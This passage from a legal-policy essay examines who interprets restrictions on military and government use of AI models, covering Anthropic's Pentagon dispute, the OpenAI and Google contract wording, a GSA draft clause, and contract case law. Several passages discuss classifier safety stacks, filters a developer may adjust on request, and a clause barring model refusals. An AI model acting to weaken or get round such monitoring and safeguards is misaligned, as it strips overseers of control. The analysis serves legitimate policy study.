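The other incident was real. Palantir is a defence software company whose platform carried Claude on classified networks. According to Albergotti's sources, it was using Anthropic's technology when US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. An Anthropic employee asked Palantir about Claude's role in the raid. A senior Palantir executive took the question as disapproval, was alarmed, and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied that it had expressed any concern.

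This is probably the incident that Michael later held against the company, although the California court's description doesn't name the executive or the vendor. The America First Policy Institute's *In Claude We Trust?* repeats reports that Anthropic hadn't known about Claude's part in the Venezuelan operation and believed this use might have broken the terms of service. That account is second-hand, comes from the government's side, and is hard to reconcile with Amodei's assurance that Anthropic had no objection, which the government did not dispute in court.

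Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use, but the D.C. Circuit still counted the episode in the Department's favour. The California judge, by contrast, wrote that a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary "whenever it asks probing questions".

Anthropic had ordinary reasons to ask whether its technology had been involved in the raid. *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, points out that President Trump and General Dan Caine had both described the raid in public. Their accounts were specific enough to make anyone at Anthropic wonder. The company couldn't see the Department's prompts, so it had few other ways to find out.

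Still, an officer who hears about a developer's question from an alarmed contractor may struggle to tell it from a threat to withdraw the service. The parties could reduce that risk by agreeing on a channel for questions and stating that a question never suspends the service. If the developer may not ask questions at all, the customer will rarely revise its first reading of a restriction.

### The wording of OpenAI's contract

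OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement against Anthropic. It published some of the deal's clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Sam Altman, its chief executive, later admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". After protests from users and employees of OpenAI and Google, the company announced additional wording for the agreement on 2 March.

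The original clauses let the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes" and then set limits, nearly all of them tied to existing rules:

| Subject | What the clause forbids | What it leaves open | Who fills the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons | Directing them independently where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control | Any weapon for which no rule requires human control | The Department, which writes much of the policy |
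| Other high-stakes decisions | Taking over decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules | Decisions that no rule reserves for a human | The Department, within the statutes |
| Americans' private information | "Unconstrained monitoring", as consistent with the listed surveillance laws and orders | Monitoring under some constraint, however light | Government lawyers in the first instance |
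| Domestic policing | Law-enforcement work, except as the Posse Comitatus Act (which limits the military's role in policing) and other laws permit | Whatever the exceptions cover | Government lawyers in the first instance |

OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. The published text dates the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to January 2023, but it gives no date for "law, regulation, or Department policy". Tillipman observes that the public can't tell how this freeze works without the full agreement. Even if it works, government lawyers can still change their interpretation of the old rules.

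The March amendment has prohibitions of its own. Its first sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws", names the Fourth Amendment and two statutes, and provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The word "mass" no longer appears, so the ban could cover surveillance of a single American.

How much the surveillance ban protects anyone depends partly on its opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws." The phrase might only mean that the ban is in keeping with the law. It might also mean that the ban covers only surveillance that was already illegal. Tillipman finds the phrase unclear on its face but, given the rest of the agreement, reads it as a reference to legal authorities that the Pentagon interprets and applies. On that view, government lawyers decide which surveillance the ban covers.

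**"Intentionally"** limits the ban to using the system for the purpose of watching Americans. It leaves open what happens when information about Americans turns up in work done for another purpose. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought bulk location data generated by a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of the users were American, the purchase covered nearly a million Americans, arguably without intentional surveillance. The Department fills this gap simply by describing the purpose of its project, and Tillipman warns that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition". She suggests defining domestic surveillance to include incidental results that the user could have foreseen, or setting up controls for handling them.

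The amendment's second sentence records that the Department "understands" the limitation to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans. "Deliberate" has the same weakness as "intentionally", but adding "tracking" and "monitoring" helps. The government has long held that "surveillance" means collecting information, not searching it afterwards, so a ban on surveillance alone might have permitted most of what a language model does. The other two words more naturally include analysis. However, Laperruque points out that the cited laws don't generally define either word, and OpenAI has not indicated that the contract does. An analyst who asks once where somebody spent last Tuesday might deny that he is tracking anyone. The Department would again be the first to decide whether he was, although OpenAI could quote the Department's recorded understanding in a dispute.

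The same sentence extends the ban to "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This is the amendment's clearest gain. It directly addresses the practice that Amodei had called a gap in the law, and the word "use" should cover data the Department bought before the contract began. The Department could still argue that the ban doesn't cover location records with the names removed, which a capable model might match to people again. The clause also doesn't mention information that anyone can collect from the internet for free. That omission could matter, because Michael complained that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people".

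Finally, OpenAI reports that the Department "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement. The two sentences of new contract wording that OpenAI published don't include this exclusion. Taken at face value, the exclusion rules out some of the agencies most likely to use the service for large-scale surveillance, and Laperruque considers it meaningful. But he asks whether it covers joint task forces that include intelligence staff, and whether an intelligence agency could have another part of the Department run its searches. The Department will probably decide those questions in practice, unless unpublished terms already cover them, because it controls how its task forces are staffed and how its work is divided.

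### Limits defined by law, and OpenAI's reply

Tillipman argues more broadly that the way a contract frames its limits determines who has the authority to interpret them. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit bans that it could enforce. OpenAI accepted similar limits but defined them through laws and Department policies, which leaves discretion with the government. Under an "any lawful use" clause, she writes, the government is "the first and often only interpreter in the moment", and the supplier can object only afterwards.

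This helps explain why the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI what looked like the same red lines it had just rejected from Anthropic, a decision that puzzled Laperruque. When a limit is taken from existing law, the Department promises very little beyond what it already owes. Tillipman adds that OpenAI's structure removed the fear that a supplier would disable the system during an operation.

Her argument fits the February clauses better than the March ones. A judge would have to go back to the surveillance statutes to apply February's "unconstrained monitoring", but could interpret March's "tracking" and "commercially acquired" without them. A clause that refers to the law gives the government an advantage in a dispute with the developer, because the government applies those rules every day and sometimes interprets them in secret. The government's view of the law is still not final.

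OpenAI replies that its protection doesn't depend on the wording. It runs the models on cloud servers, keeps "full discretion" over what it calls its safety stack, and has engineers and researchers with security clearances working alongside the government. The safety stack includes classifiers, which are programs that sort requests or answers into permitted and forbidden. OpenAI says it can update these classifiers and verify for itself that nobody crosses the red lines, though it's unclear how much it can observe on a classified system. It also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon or another local device, which the agreement doesn't allow. As a last resort, it could end the contract.

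If that is right, OpenAI has more practical control over the first reading than Anthropic ever had, because the monitoring software on Claude Gov couldn't block anything. Tillipman agrees that the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in the deal. But she asks which provision prevails if the stack blocks a lawful use that the contract permits, and the published clauses don't specify this. Hegseth's memorandum suggests that the Department would expect the block to be removed. Altman told his employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped that good enough models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". So OpenAI's control over the first reading depends on the government's willingness to tolerate the stack, and on the lack of an equally good rival that is easier to work with.

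### Google and xAI

Google's agreement is known only from press reports. The Information, a technology news outlet, cited a source in describing it. Reuters covered that report but could not verify it, and The Jerusalem Post carried the Reuters story. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* separately cites a source who confirmed that the deal allows "all lawful use".

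The reported terms describe Google's AI as "not intended for" two uses and add that it "should not be used for" them. The two uses are mass surveillance within the US and autonomous weapons, and after them comes the condition "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Not intended for" states a purpose, and "should" is weaker than the "shall" in OpenAI's amendment. A court might still treat the words as a promise, though Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thought they were only "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". The oversight condition is also ambiguous. It may apply only to weapons, or it may also permit mass surveillance with appropriate human supervision. The reported terms give no one the authority to decide what counts as "appropriate", so the people using the system would presumably decide.

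Another sentence provides that the agreement "does not confer any right to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. This doesn't stop Google from complaining, and it protects only lawful decisions. But if the two sides disagreed about whether a use was lawful, Google could not use the contract to block it, and the government's answer would stand in the meantime. Google has also reportedly agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI claims control over its technical safeguards. If the reports are accurate, this contract gives the customer nearly all of the authority to decide first what the restrictions mean.

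Even less is known about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. A Pentagon official told Albergotti in February that its Grok model was already on board for classified work, and Michael listed xAI among the companies that had accepted the Pentagon's terms. None of these accounts quotes any restriction from xAI's contract. Altman expected a competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, to tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want", but a rival's prediction isn't evidence of what xAI signed.

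### Civilian agencies and private customers

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the US government, tried to extend the Pentagon's approach to civilian agencies. On 6 March 2026 it released a draft clause for its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts for supplies and services. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* reports that the draft required contractors to grant an irrevocable licence to use their AI systems "for any lawful government purpose". Tillipman notes that it would also have barred the systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of a contractor's "discretionary policies", so the clause would have covered the model's own behaviour as well as the usage policy.

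Industry asked for more time, and the GSA postponed the clause from one Schedule update to the next, as GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* reported. On 17 June it published a revised version, which applies only where a language model processes government data, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. The revision also moves away from the broad licence for any lawful purpose, and the government must give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before it ends a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The clause was still a proposal on 20 July, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) wrote about it in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

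The case for letting the customer decide is weaker for a civilian agency. Its officials answer to the President just as the Pentagon's do, and they can't foresee every use of AI either. But a housing or tax office rarely has only 90 seconds to act. If a model refuses a request or a supplier questions a project, the agency can usually do the work another way until the contract question is resolved.

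A bank or a security firm can fairly say that it knows its business better than the developer does, that it can't predict every use, and that a sudden suspension would hurt. But private customers have no public mandate, because the people they watch didn't choose their directors and can't vote them out. "Any lawful use" would also restrict them less than it restricts the government, because the Fourth Amendment doesn't restrain private companies. Commercial users of Claude already work under a stricter policy than the Pentagon did, with monitoring that can sometimes intervene. Military contractors are an awkward middle case. The Department demanded a clause from Anthropic that would also have let its contractors and subcontractors use Claude for all lawful purposes, so employees of private companies would often have been the first to interpret the clause, relying on a mandate that belongs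 to the government.

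## The case for the courts: how judges read an unclear contract term

A judge normally has nothing to gain from how a restriction is interpreted, while the developer and the customer both do. Judges are also the default choice, because either party can ask a court to settle a contract's meaning if the contract names nobody else to do it.

Judges usually publish their reasons, whereas Microsoft kept most of its own private in the Unit 8200 case. A trial judge's public ruling on the word "surveillance" wouldn't bind other trial judges, but it would help other developers and customers predict how the next court would read the word. A ruling on a standard usage policy could guide thousands of customers, because American courts try to read standard terms the same way for everyone who signs them. A court can also order a party to comply with its final reading and punish a party that refuses.

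However, a court interpreting a contract decides only what the parties agreed. When the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted Anthropic an injunction in March 2026, Judge Lin wrote that whether the company or the Department should decide which uses of Claude are safe was a "public policy question" that was "not for this Court to answer". Whether a particular database search broke a signed contract would have been a narrower question, of a kind judges routinely answer.

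### What is chicken?

American law students often learn how judges read unclear contract terms from *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. International Sales Corp.*, a 1960 New York case. Open Casebook's *Interpretation* reprints the opinion along with parts of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. A Swiss company had ordered frozen chicken in two sizes from a New York exporter. The larger birds turned out to be stewing chicken, which is older and tougher than the young birds people broil or fry. The buyer sued, and Judge Friendly wrote that the issue was "what is chicken?"

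Friendly started with the word "chicken", which was ambiguous because dictionaries gave both meanings. Then he looked at the rest of the contract. The buyer argued that the smaller birds had to be young, because old ones don't come in that size, so the larger ones must be young too. Friendly replied that a seller could fill an order for two sizes of apples with two different kinds. The exporter pointed out that the contract called for "Government Inspected" chicken, and that the Department of Agriculture's rules listed stewing chicken as a class of chicken. Friendly thought this argument had some merit.

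The judge next considered the negotiations. The buyer's cables were mostly in German but used the English word "chicken", supposedly because the German "Huhn" includes stewing birds. But the exporter's officer testified that he had asked the buyer's contact in New York what kind he wanted and was told "any kind of chickens".

The buyer also tried to prove that poultry traders used "chicken" to mean young chicken. Because the exporter was new to the trade, the buyer had to show that the exporter actually knew of this usage or that practically everyone did. One of the buyer's witnesses said he would understand "chicken" to mean a broiler, but when he wanted broilers for his own business he wrote "broiler". A witness for the exporter said that chicken is "everything except a goose, a duck, and a turkey". Prices also weakened the buyer's case. The buyer had offered 33 cents a pound for the larger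 birds when young ones of that size cost at least 35, and it could hardly have expected the exporter to sell at a loss.

Friendly never ruled that "chicken" always includes old hens. The buyer had the burden of proving the narrower meaning and failed, so it lost.

### The same steps applied to "surveillance"

Suppose a data-analysis company licenses a model under terms that forbid "mass surveillance". It buys a year of location records for two million phones and has the model work out who visits whom. The developer sues, and the company replies that it has not watched anyone, because other firms collected the records before it started using the model.

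Both sides could probably find support in the dictionary again. Under the Restatement, words have their ordinary meaning unless the parties intended otherwise, and technical terms have their technical meaning when the parties use them within the field. An intelligence agency could point to the government's long-held view that surveillance means collecting information. The developer could answer, as Wittes did, that "mass surveillance" is not a term of art. According to the Restatement's official comments, people often misuse technical terms.

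The rest of the contract may help more, because judges prefer an interpretation that gives every term some effect. If the licence already requires the customer to obey the law, a ban that covered only illegal surveillance would add nothing, so a judge would lean towards a reading that covers some lawful surveillance too. OpenAI could use this argument if the Pentagon claimed that "Consistent with applicable laws" limits the March amendment to what was already illegal. The argument isn't conclusive, because even carefully tailored contracts sometimes contain redundant terms. It also wouldn't settle whether analysis counts as surveillance.

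A judge would also give great weight to the parties' main purpose if they shared it or one party had reason to know the other's. A developer that wanted a restriction to fill a gap in the law would have to show that the customer knew this when it signed. Amodei's emails to Michael would be good evidence of that, unlike a blog post written after the signing.

A judge might learn even more from the parties' drafts. *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an email from the Pentagon's side of the negotiations. The email's writer had deleted "unlawful" from the section on bulk collection and wanted to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with". If the parties had signed that version, the deletion would suggest that they expected the section to cover some lawful collection. The original phrase, "only as permitted under" a statute, arguably means that some law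 must allow the practice, while "in accordance with" may mean only that no law forbids it.

Courts differ on when they would consider those emails. In most US states, judges consult outside evidence only if the text is ambiguous, whereas under the Restatement and in a minority of states they consider the circumstances from the start. "Surveillance" is probably ambiguous enough for a court to consider the emails under either approach.

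But the emails could also show that the parties never agreed. Under the Restatement, if only one party knew that they meant different things, the court applies the other party's meaning. If both knew, or neither had reason to know, neither is bound by the other's meaning. The party that sues on the promise then tends to lose, because it can't show that the other side made that promise. After months of argument over the two restrictions, neither Anthropic nor the Department could easily have claimed not to know that the other meant something different.

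Judges also consider how the parties behaved after signing. If the customer repeatedly uses the model in a certain way and the developer knows but doesn't object, a judge will treat that as strong evidence of what they meant. Anthropic couldn't see the Department's prompts, so its silence about them would prove very little. OpenAI says it has security-cleared staff working alongside the government, and its silence might count for more if those staff watched analysts track Americans for a year. A single operation doesn't establish a pattern, and a party can't improve its position through self-serving conduct.

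AI companies have probably not been selling to intelligence agencies for long enough to have a settled trade usage. A developer that is new to intelligence work resembles the exporter in *Frigaliment*, so an agency would have to prove that the developer knew how intelligence agencies use the disputed word. But the evidence about the witness who wrote "broiler" when he wanted a young chicken could help the customer. OpenAI's amendment lists "tracking" and "monitoring" as well as "surveillance", so a customer could argue that a developer that wanted to ban analysis would have said so. The commercial background might also hurt the developer, because a judge would doubt that it meant to forbid the analysis of location records if it knew that this was the customer's whole business.

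The parties won't foresee every use, which was Michael's great worry. If they left out a term that is essential to deciding their rights, the court supplies a reasonable one. Under the Restatement's comments, judges should rely on "community standards of fairness and policy" rather than imagine what the parties would have bargained for. A contract therefore doesn't need to list every exception in advance. This approach also gives judges some real power over policy, and nobody elects federal judges either, although a higher court can correct them.

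### Reading the term against its author

If a term still has two reasonable meanings after all of this, a judge may apply contra proferentem, the rule that courts interpret an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. Trans-Lex, an online collection of commercial law, reproduces the rule as section 206 of the Restatement. Leib and Thel (2016) note that the rule is a first principle of insurance law, but that people assume it is important in other contracts without examining it carefully. They also ask whether judges use the rule to avoid juries, who are supposed to decide what an ambiguous term means.

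A developer's standard usage policy is an obvious candidate for the rule because the customer had no say in the wording. The judge would choose the meaning that favors the customer, so "surveillance" might cover only gathering data. A developer that expects this has a good reason to write "including analysis of data gathered by others" into the policy from the start.

However, this incentive is weaker than it looks. An insurer that drafts a policy badly has to pay the claim, but when a developer drafts a surveillance ban badly, the customer can continue the surveillance and most of the harm falls on the people in the database. The rule is meant to protect the weaker party to the contract, not the people the ban was meant to protect.

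The rule also loses most of its force when both sides have worked on the wording. In *Joyner v. Adams*, a 1987 North Carolina case that Open Casebook also reprints, a property developer had to finish developing some land by a deadline or pay extra rent. He had laid the roads, water pipes and sewers for the last lot but hadn't put up the building. The trial judge found that the two sides had meant different things, read the clause against the developer, treating him as its drafter, and awarded the landowner $93,695.75. The appeal court disagreed because both sides knew the business and had similar bargaining power, they had examined the clause during long negotiations, and nothing showed that one of them had chosen the words. It sent the case back for the trial judge to determine what each side had known about the other's meaning.

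The Pentagon's contract talks involved emails over single phrases, so they looked much more like *Joyner* than like an insurance policy. A court would have had little reason to read the result against Anthropic just because Anthropic wrote the first draft. Commercial lawyers often add a sentence excluding the rule to remove any doubt. If a customer insists on its own standard wording, such as an "any lawful use" clause, the rule could favour the developer.

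### Clauses that let one party decide

The parties can also agree that one of them will decide what a restriction covers. They might ban "mass surveillance, as determined by the developer", or "as determined by the customer". Judges generally respect such a clause but keep some control over how the deciding party uses it.

In *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co. v. Bruch* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court dealt with a contract that gave neither side the authority to interpret it. Firestone had sold five plants, and most of the salaried staff kept their jobs under the new owner. Six of them claimed the termination pay that Firestone's benefit plan promised to workers it released because of a "reduction in workforce". Firestone, which both ran the plan and would have had to pay, decided that a sale was not a reduction. It argued that interpreting a plan is inherently discretionary, so judges should overturn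 its interpretation only if it was arbitrary. The Court rejected that argument and held that judges must interpret a plan for themselves unless it gives the administrator discretion to decide who is eligible or to construe its terms. If the plan gives that discretion, judges must accept the administrator's interpretation as long as it is reasonable.

The Court based this rule on trust law, under which a trustee owes loyalty to the beneficiaries. A developer owes its customer no such duty, so *Firestone* is only an analogy. It is still a fairly close one because, as the Court noted, judges had treated benefit plans much the same way under ordinary contract law before Congress passed the statute. If an AI contract doesn't say who interprets it, courts would probably defer to neither party, however much the developer knows about models or the customer about operations.

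*Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Glenn* (2008) concerned a party with both discretion and a stake in the result. MetLife decided disability claims under a plan for Sears employees and paid the successful ones itself. It sent Wanda Glenn, who had a heart condition, to lawyers who helped her persuade the government that she could do no work, and it took three-quarters of the backdated benefits she won. MetLife then found that she could do a desk job and stopped paying her. The U.S. Supreme Court held that MetLife still deserved deference, but that judges must weigh its conflict of interest along with other factors. The conflict can decide a close case. It counts for more if the company has a history of biased decisions, and for very little if the company separates the people who decide claims from those responsible for its finances.

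MetLife had also argued that an employer who sets up such a plan accepts the conflict. The Court answered that a judge must still check a conflicted decision-maker's decisions, even when the employer approved the decision-maker. A customer that signs an "as determined by the developer" clause could use the Court's answer to argue that a judge must still check the developer's decisions.

American law also implies a duty of good faith in every contract. Courts often use it to limit how a party uses its discretion, but they differ over how far it applies when a contract grants "sole discretion". Those words make a party's decision harder to challenge, but a developer that invoked a surveillance ban just to escape an unprofitable contract would still risk being found in breach of the duty.

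The leading British case is the UK Supreme Court's *Braganza (Appellant) v BP Shipping Limited and another (Respondents)* (2015). Renford Braganza, the chief engineer of an oil tanker, disappeared in the Atlantic in 2009. His contract denied death benefits if "in the opinion of the Company or its insurers" he had died through his own wilful act. A BP inquiry into whether its safety systems needed improving concluded that he had probably jumped, and a manager refused to pay his widow based on the inquiry's report. She won by three votes to two. The judges asked whether BP had decided rationally, in good faith and consistently with the purpose of the contract, rather than what they would have decided themselves, and they looked at its process as well as its answer. Suicide is so unlikely that BP needed cogent evidence for it, and the manager had relied on a report written for another purpose.

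Businesses get less help from *Braganza* than employees do. Travers Smith's *Braganza 10 years on*, a law firm's review, describes later judges as reluctant to second-guess experienced commercial parties, who may usually put their own interests first. In a dispute over a $250 million financing, one judge declined to examine how ExxonMobil made its decision, although Lehman Brothers still got most of ExxonMobil's valuation overturned. In another case, a policy let an insurer decide a question "to Our satisfaction". According to RK LLP's *UK Acorn Finance Limited v Markel UK Limited* (2020), the judge held that those words made the insurer the decision-maker and asked only whether a reasonable decision-maker could have reached the same conclusion. Keating Chambers' *A constraint on or protection from the exercise of contractual discretions* notes that senior judges are still debating how far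 *Braganza* should reach.

Small differences in wording can decide whether the court or the developer interprets a restriction. In a case described by Travers Smith, a currency-trading firm had the right to cancel transactions where there had been abusive trading, and the judge held that the court had to decide whether any abuse had occurred. By the same logic, a developer that may suspend the service "if the customer engages in mass surveillance" has no authority to decide what mass surveillance is. It gets that authority if the clause adds "in the developer's opinion". A developer with an unconditional right to end the contract needs neither clause, because English courts generally don't ask for reasons when a business uses such a right.

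If judges applied these three cases to the company with two million phones' worth of location records, they might test the two clauses like this:

| What the judge would ask | "As determined by the developer" | "As determined by the customer" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the interpretation reasonable? (*Firestone*) | Treating the project as surveillance would pass, but treating a search of the company's own payroll that way would not | Limiting surveillance to gathering might pass, but leaving out live tracking of a whole city would not |
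| Did a conflict of interest affect it? (*Glenn*) | The developer may want to keep a large account or to calm the press; keeping its policy staff apart from sales would help | The customer nearly always wants its own project to go ahead; a decision by lawyers outside the project would help |
| Was the decision rational, and based on evidence? (*Braganza*) | The developer would need evidence of the actual use, which it may be unable to see | The customer would have to check what its analysts really did, not just how they had described the project |

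A judge could uphold the developer's ban on the project under the first clause and the customer's approval of it under the second. In hard cases, the choice of clause largely decides the result, and the court rejects only interpretations that are unreasonable or dishonest. The second clause is more troubling because the customer could interpret the ban so narrowly that it restricts almost nothing. A judge would have some grounds for resisting that result, since courts try not to leave a term with no effect.

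*Braganza* was about a finding of fact, whereas *Firestone* expressly covers the power to interpret words. The phrase "as determined by" could refer to either power, so a drafter who wants to grant both should write that the named party decides what the restriction means and whether a particular use breaks it.

### People outside the contract

The people whom a surveillance ban protects usually can't ask a court to enforce it. In American law, an outsider can sue on a contract only if the parties intended it to benefit him, and courts are reluctant to find that the parties intended to benefit the general public. A ban on the surveillance "of Americans" at least names a group, but many commercial contracts deny rights to anyone except the parties, and a customer with good lawyers would ask for such a clause. Congress gave workers like those in *Firestone* an express right to sue over their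 benefits, but people who appear in a location database have no comparable right under an AI licence.

A court will therefore interpret the restriction only if the developer or the customer brings a case, so a loose reading that suits both will not come before a judge. A developer may have little reason to sue a paying customer over a breach that causes it no loss. A lawsuit seems more likely after the developer has suspended the service and the customer wants it back.

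People under surveillance can sometimes sue under privacy statutes or the Constitution instead. The judge would then apply those laws rather than the contract, so the suit would not stop surveillance that the contract forbids but the law allows. The parties could fix this by expressly giving outsiders a right to sue under the contract, but neither has much to gain from letting millions more people sue.

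### Recent cases on AI terms

No court appears to have interpreted an AI developer's usage policy in 2025 or 2026, so the benefits of precedent are still hypothetical. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that Judge Lin's August judgment for Anthropic was based on the Pentagon's retaliation for the company's criticism.

Two California rulings against xAI concerned whether users had accepted its terms at all. One judge refused to send a privacy suit to Texas because Grok's sign-up and chat screens didn't give clear enough notice of the terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. In October 2026, xAI failed to force a subscription dispute into arbitration because of a similar lack of notice, Tech Times UK's *Grok Sued for $100 Million Over 9-Step Subscription Cancelation* (2026)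 reported. A usage policy that users reach through the same screens might also lack clear enough notice, in which case a court would never interpret it.

Courts are closer to interpreting restrictions that other companies place on AI developers. Reddit has sued Anthropic for breach of contract, among other claims, over taking Reddit users' posts to train AI. A federal judge held that copyright law doesn't displace those claims and returned the case to state court, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims*. The state court may therefore have to interpret Reddit's user agreement, and this time Anthropic would argue for the looser reading.

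The nearest parallel to an argument about "surveillance" is a dispute between Fastcase, a legal data supplier, and Alexi, an AI legal-research company that licensed its data. In *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025), Proskauer expected the case to depend on broad terms such as "internal research" and "publication". Alexi asked for an emergency order restoring its access to updated data, but in December 2025 the court found the harm Alexi feared "too speculative". In June 2026 Fastcase asked the judge to decide part of the case without a trial. It argued that no amount of "linguistic gymnastics" could turn Alexi's copying and distribution into permitted internal use, according to Law360's *AI Company's Violations Of Data Use Contract Clear, Legal Research Firm Says* (2026).

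## Courts when the customer is a government

American judges read a government contract much as they read a private one. In *Lynch v. United States* (1934), the Supreme Court held that ordinary contract law generally governs the government's rights and duties under its contracts. A judge would therefore interpret the word "surveillance" in the same way whether the customer was an army or a bank. But the procedure gives a government customer some advantages before any judge hears the case.

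### The contracting officer decides first

Suppose a developer sells a model directly to a federal agency under a contract that forbids mass surveillance, then learns that analysts are running the model over purchased location records. The developer could sue a private customer immediately, but under the Contract Disputes Act of 1978 it must first submit a written claim to the contracting officer, the official who signs and manages the contract for the government. The claim could ask whether the ban covers the analysis, without asking for money, because federal procurement rules define a claim to include a demand for the "interpretation of contract terms".

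The contracting officer works for the customer, so is not neutral. By law, officers are still supposed to use their own judgement rather than adopt a commander's preferred answer. An officer has 60 days to decide a smaller claim. For a larger one, the officer must within 60 days either decide or say when a decision will come. If the officer misses the deadline, the developer can treat the delay as a refusal.

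The developer then has 90 days to appeal to a board of contract appeals, or 12 months to sue in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government. The Armed Services Board hears most defence disputes that go to a board. Its judges specialise in contract law but are Defense Department employees, so a developer that doubts their independence may prefer the court. The board and the court both consider the question afresh. In *Wilner v. United States* (1994), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from both, held that a judge need not accept a contracting officer's findings even when they favour the contractor.

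Meanwhile, the developer has to keep working. The standard disputes clause requires a contractor to "proceed diligently with performance" and to comply with the contracting officer's decision until the dispute is over. That makes sense for a warship, because the Navy can't have a shipyard stop work over the price of a pump, and a shipyard that turns out to be right gets paid for the extra work. With a surveillance ban, the clause means that the agency's first reading governs how the model is used until the case ends. A contractor may stop if the government has already committed a serious breach, but stopping is very risky, because if a judge later disagrees about the breach, the contractor has broken the contract.

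The government can also end most of its contracts for its own convenience, paying for work done but not for the profit the contractor expected on the rest. A developer could therefore win a dispute over the meaning of "surveillance" and still lose the government as a customer.

Anthropic would also have had trouble bringing a claim itself, because the Department of War used Claude through partner companies and the Contract Disputes Act is for those who contract with the government directly. A subcontractor usually has to persuade the main contractor to bring a claim on its behalf. Palantir would probably have been reluctant to do this, since it reportedly went to the Pentagon after a single question from Anthropic about the Maduro raid. Anthropic may have had another option under *Avue Technologies Corp. v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2024), which involved a software maker that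 had sold subscriptions to an agency through a reseller. The Federal Circuit let the company argue before a contract appeals board that its licence terms formed a contract with the government, without deciding whether they did.

### When the agency's own answer was final

Government contracts used to give the customer much more power over their meaning. In *United States v. Moorman* (1950), a contractor preparing land for a wartime aircraft plant disagreed with the government about how much grading the specifications required. The contract made the Secretary of War's decision final. A lower court rejected his decision because the meaning of a contract is a question of law. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling and held that the parties could agree to let the Secretary decide such questions.

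In *United States v. Wunderlich* (1951), the Supreme Court went further and upheld a decision that the lower court had found arbitrary, capricious and grossly erroneous. Contractors who had built a dam for the government wanted more money, but their contract made the department head's decision on disputes final. The Court ruled against them by six votes to three because they hadn't proved fraud, which it defined as "conscious wrongdoing, an intention to cheat or be dishonest". Justice Minton reasoned that nobody had forced the contractors to sign, and wrote that if the fraud standard was too narrow, "that is a matter for Congress".

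Justice Douglas dissented, warning that "absolute discretion is a ruthless master". Justice Jackson, in a separate dissent, explained why a fraud standard would catch so little: "Men are more often bribed by their loyalties and ambitions than by money." His point applies to an intelligence agency deciding whether its own project is mass surveillance, because the lawyer who approves the project may be honest and still want the agency to succeed.

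Congress took up Minton's invitation in 1954. The Wunderlich Act let courts overturn an official's findings of fact for arbitrariness or lack of substantial evidence, as well as for fraud. It also barred government contracts from making an official's decision final on a question of law. The Contract Disputes Act keeps that rule for appeals from the boards, so a board's decision on a question of law isn't final, whatever the contract provides.

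An ordinary procurement contract therefore can't give the Pentagon final authority over what "mass surveillance" means, even if the developer agrees. But a clause giving the Pentagon discretion could come fairly close to final authority. In *Burnside-Ott Aviation Training Center v. Dalton* (1997), a Navy contract let an official decide alone how large a bonus the contractor had earned. The Federal Circuit allowed the contractor to challenge the official's decision, but only as arbitrary or capricious. If a clause let the Secretary decide "in his discretion" which projects count as surveillance, courts might review his decisions under the same standard.

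*Wunderlich* is the closest precedent for a customer that judges its own contract, and Congress rejected the result within three years. But the contractors who lost under *Wunderlich* had a strong reason to complain because the rulings left them out of pocket. A developer may have no such reason when an agency reads a surveillance ban loosely.

### Asking about an obvious gap

Courts usually read an unclear term in a government-drafted contract against the government, as they would with a private drafter. They make an exception for a patent ambiguity, meaning a gap or contradiction so obvious that a reasonable contractor would have asked about it before signing. A contractor that did not ask generally loses the dispute, even if its reading was reasonable.

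In *Beacon Construction Co. v. United States* (1963), the contract documents for a housing project conflicted over weatherstripping. The builder hadn't asked which version the government wanted, so the court refused to interpret the conflict against the government as the drafter. The rule stops bidders from spotting a contradiction, staying silent and charging extra later. It also lets every bidder price the same job.

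Courts treat hidden ambiguities differently. *Metric Constructors v. NASA* (1999) was about whether a contractor had to replace used light bulbs with new ones just before handing over a building. The Federal Circuit considered trade practice, decided that the ambiguity wasn't obvious from the text, and accepted the contractor's reading.

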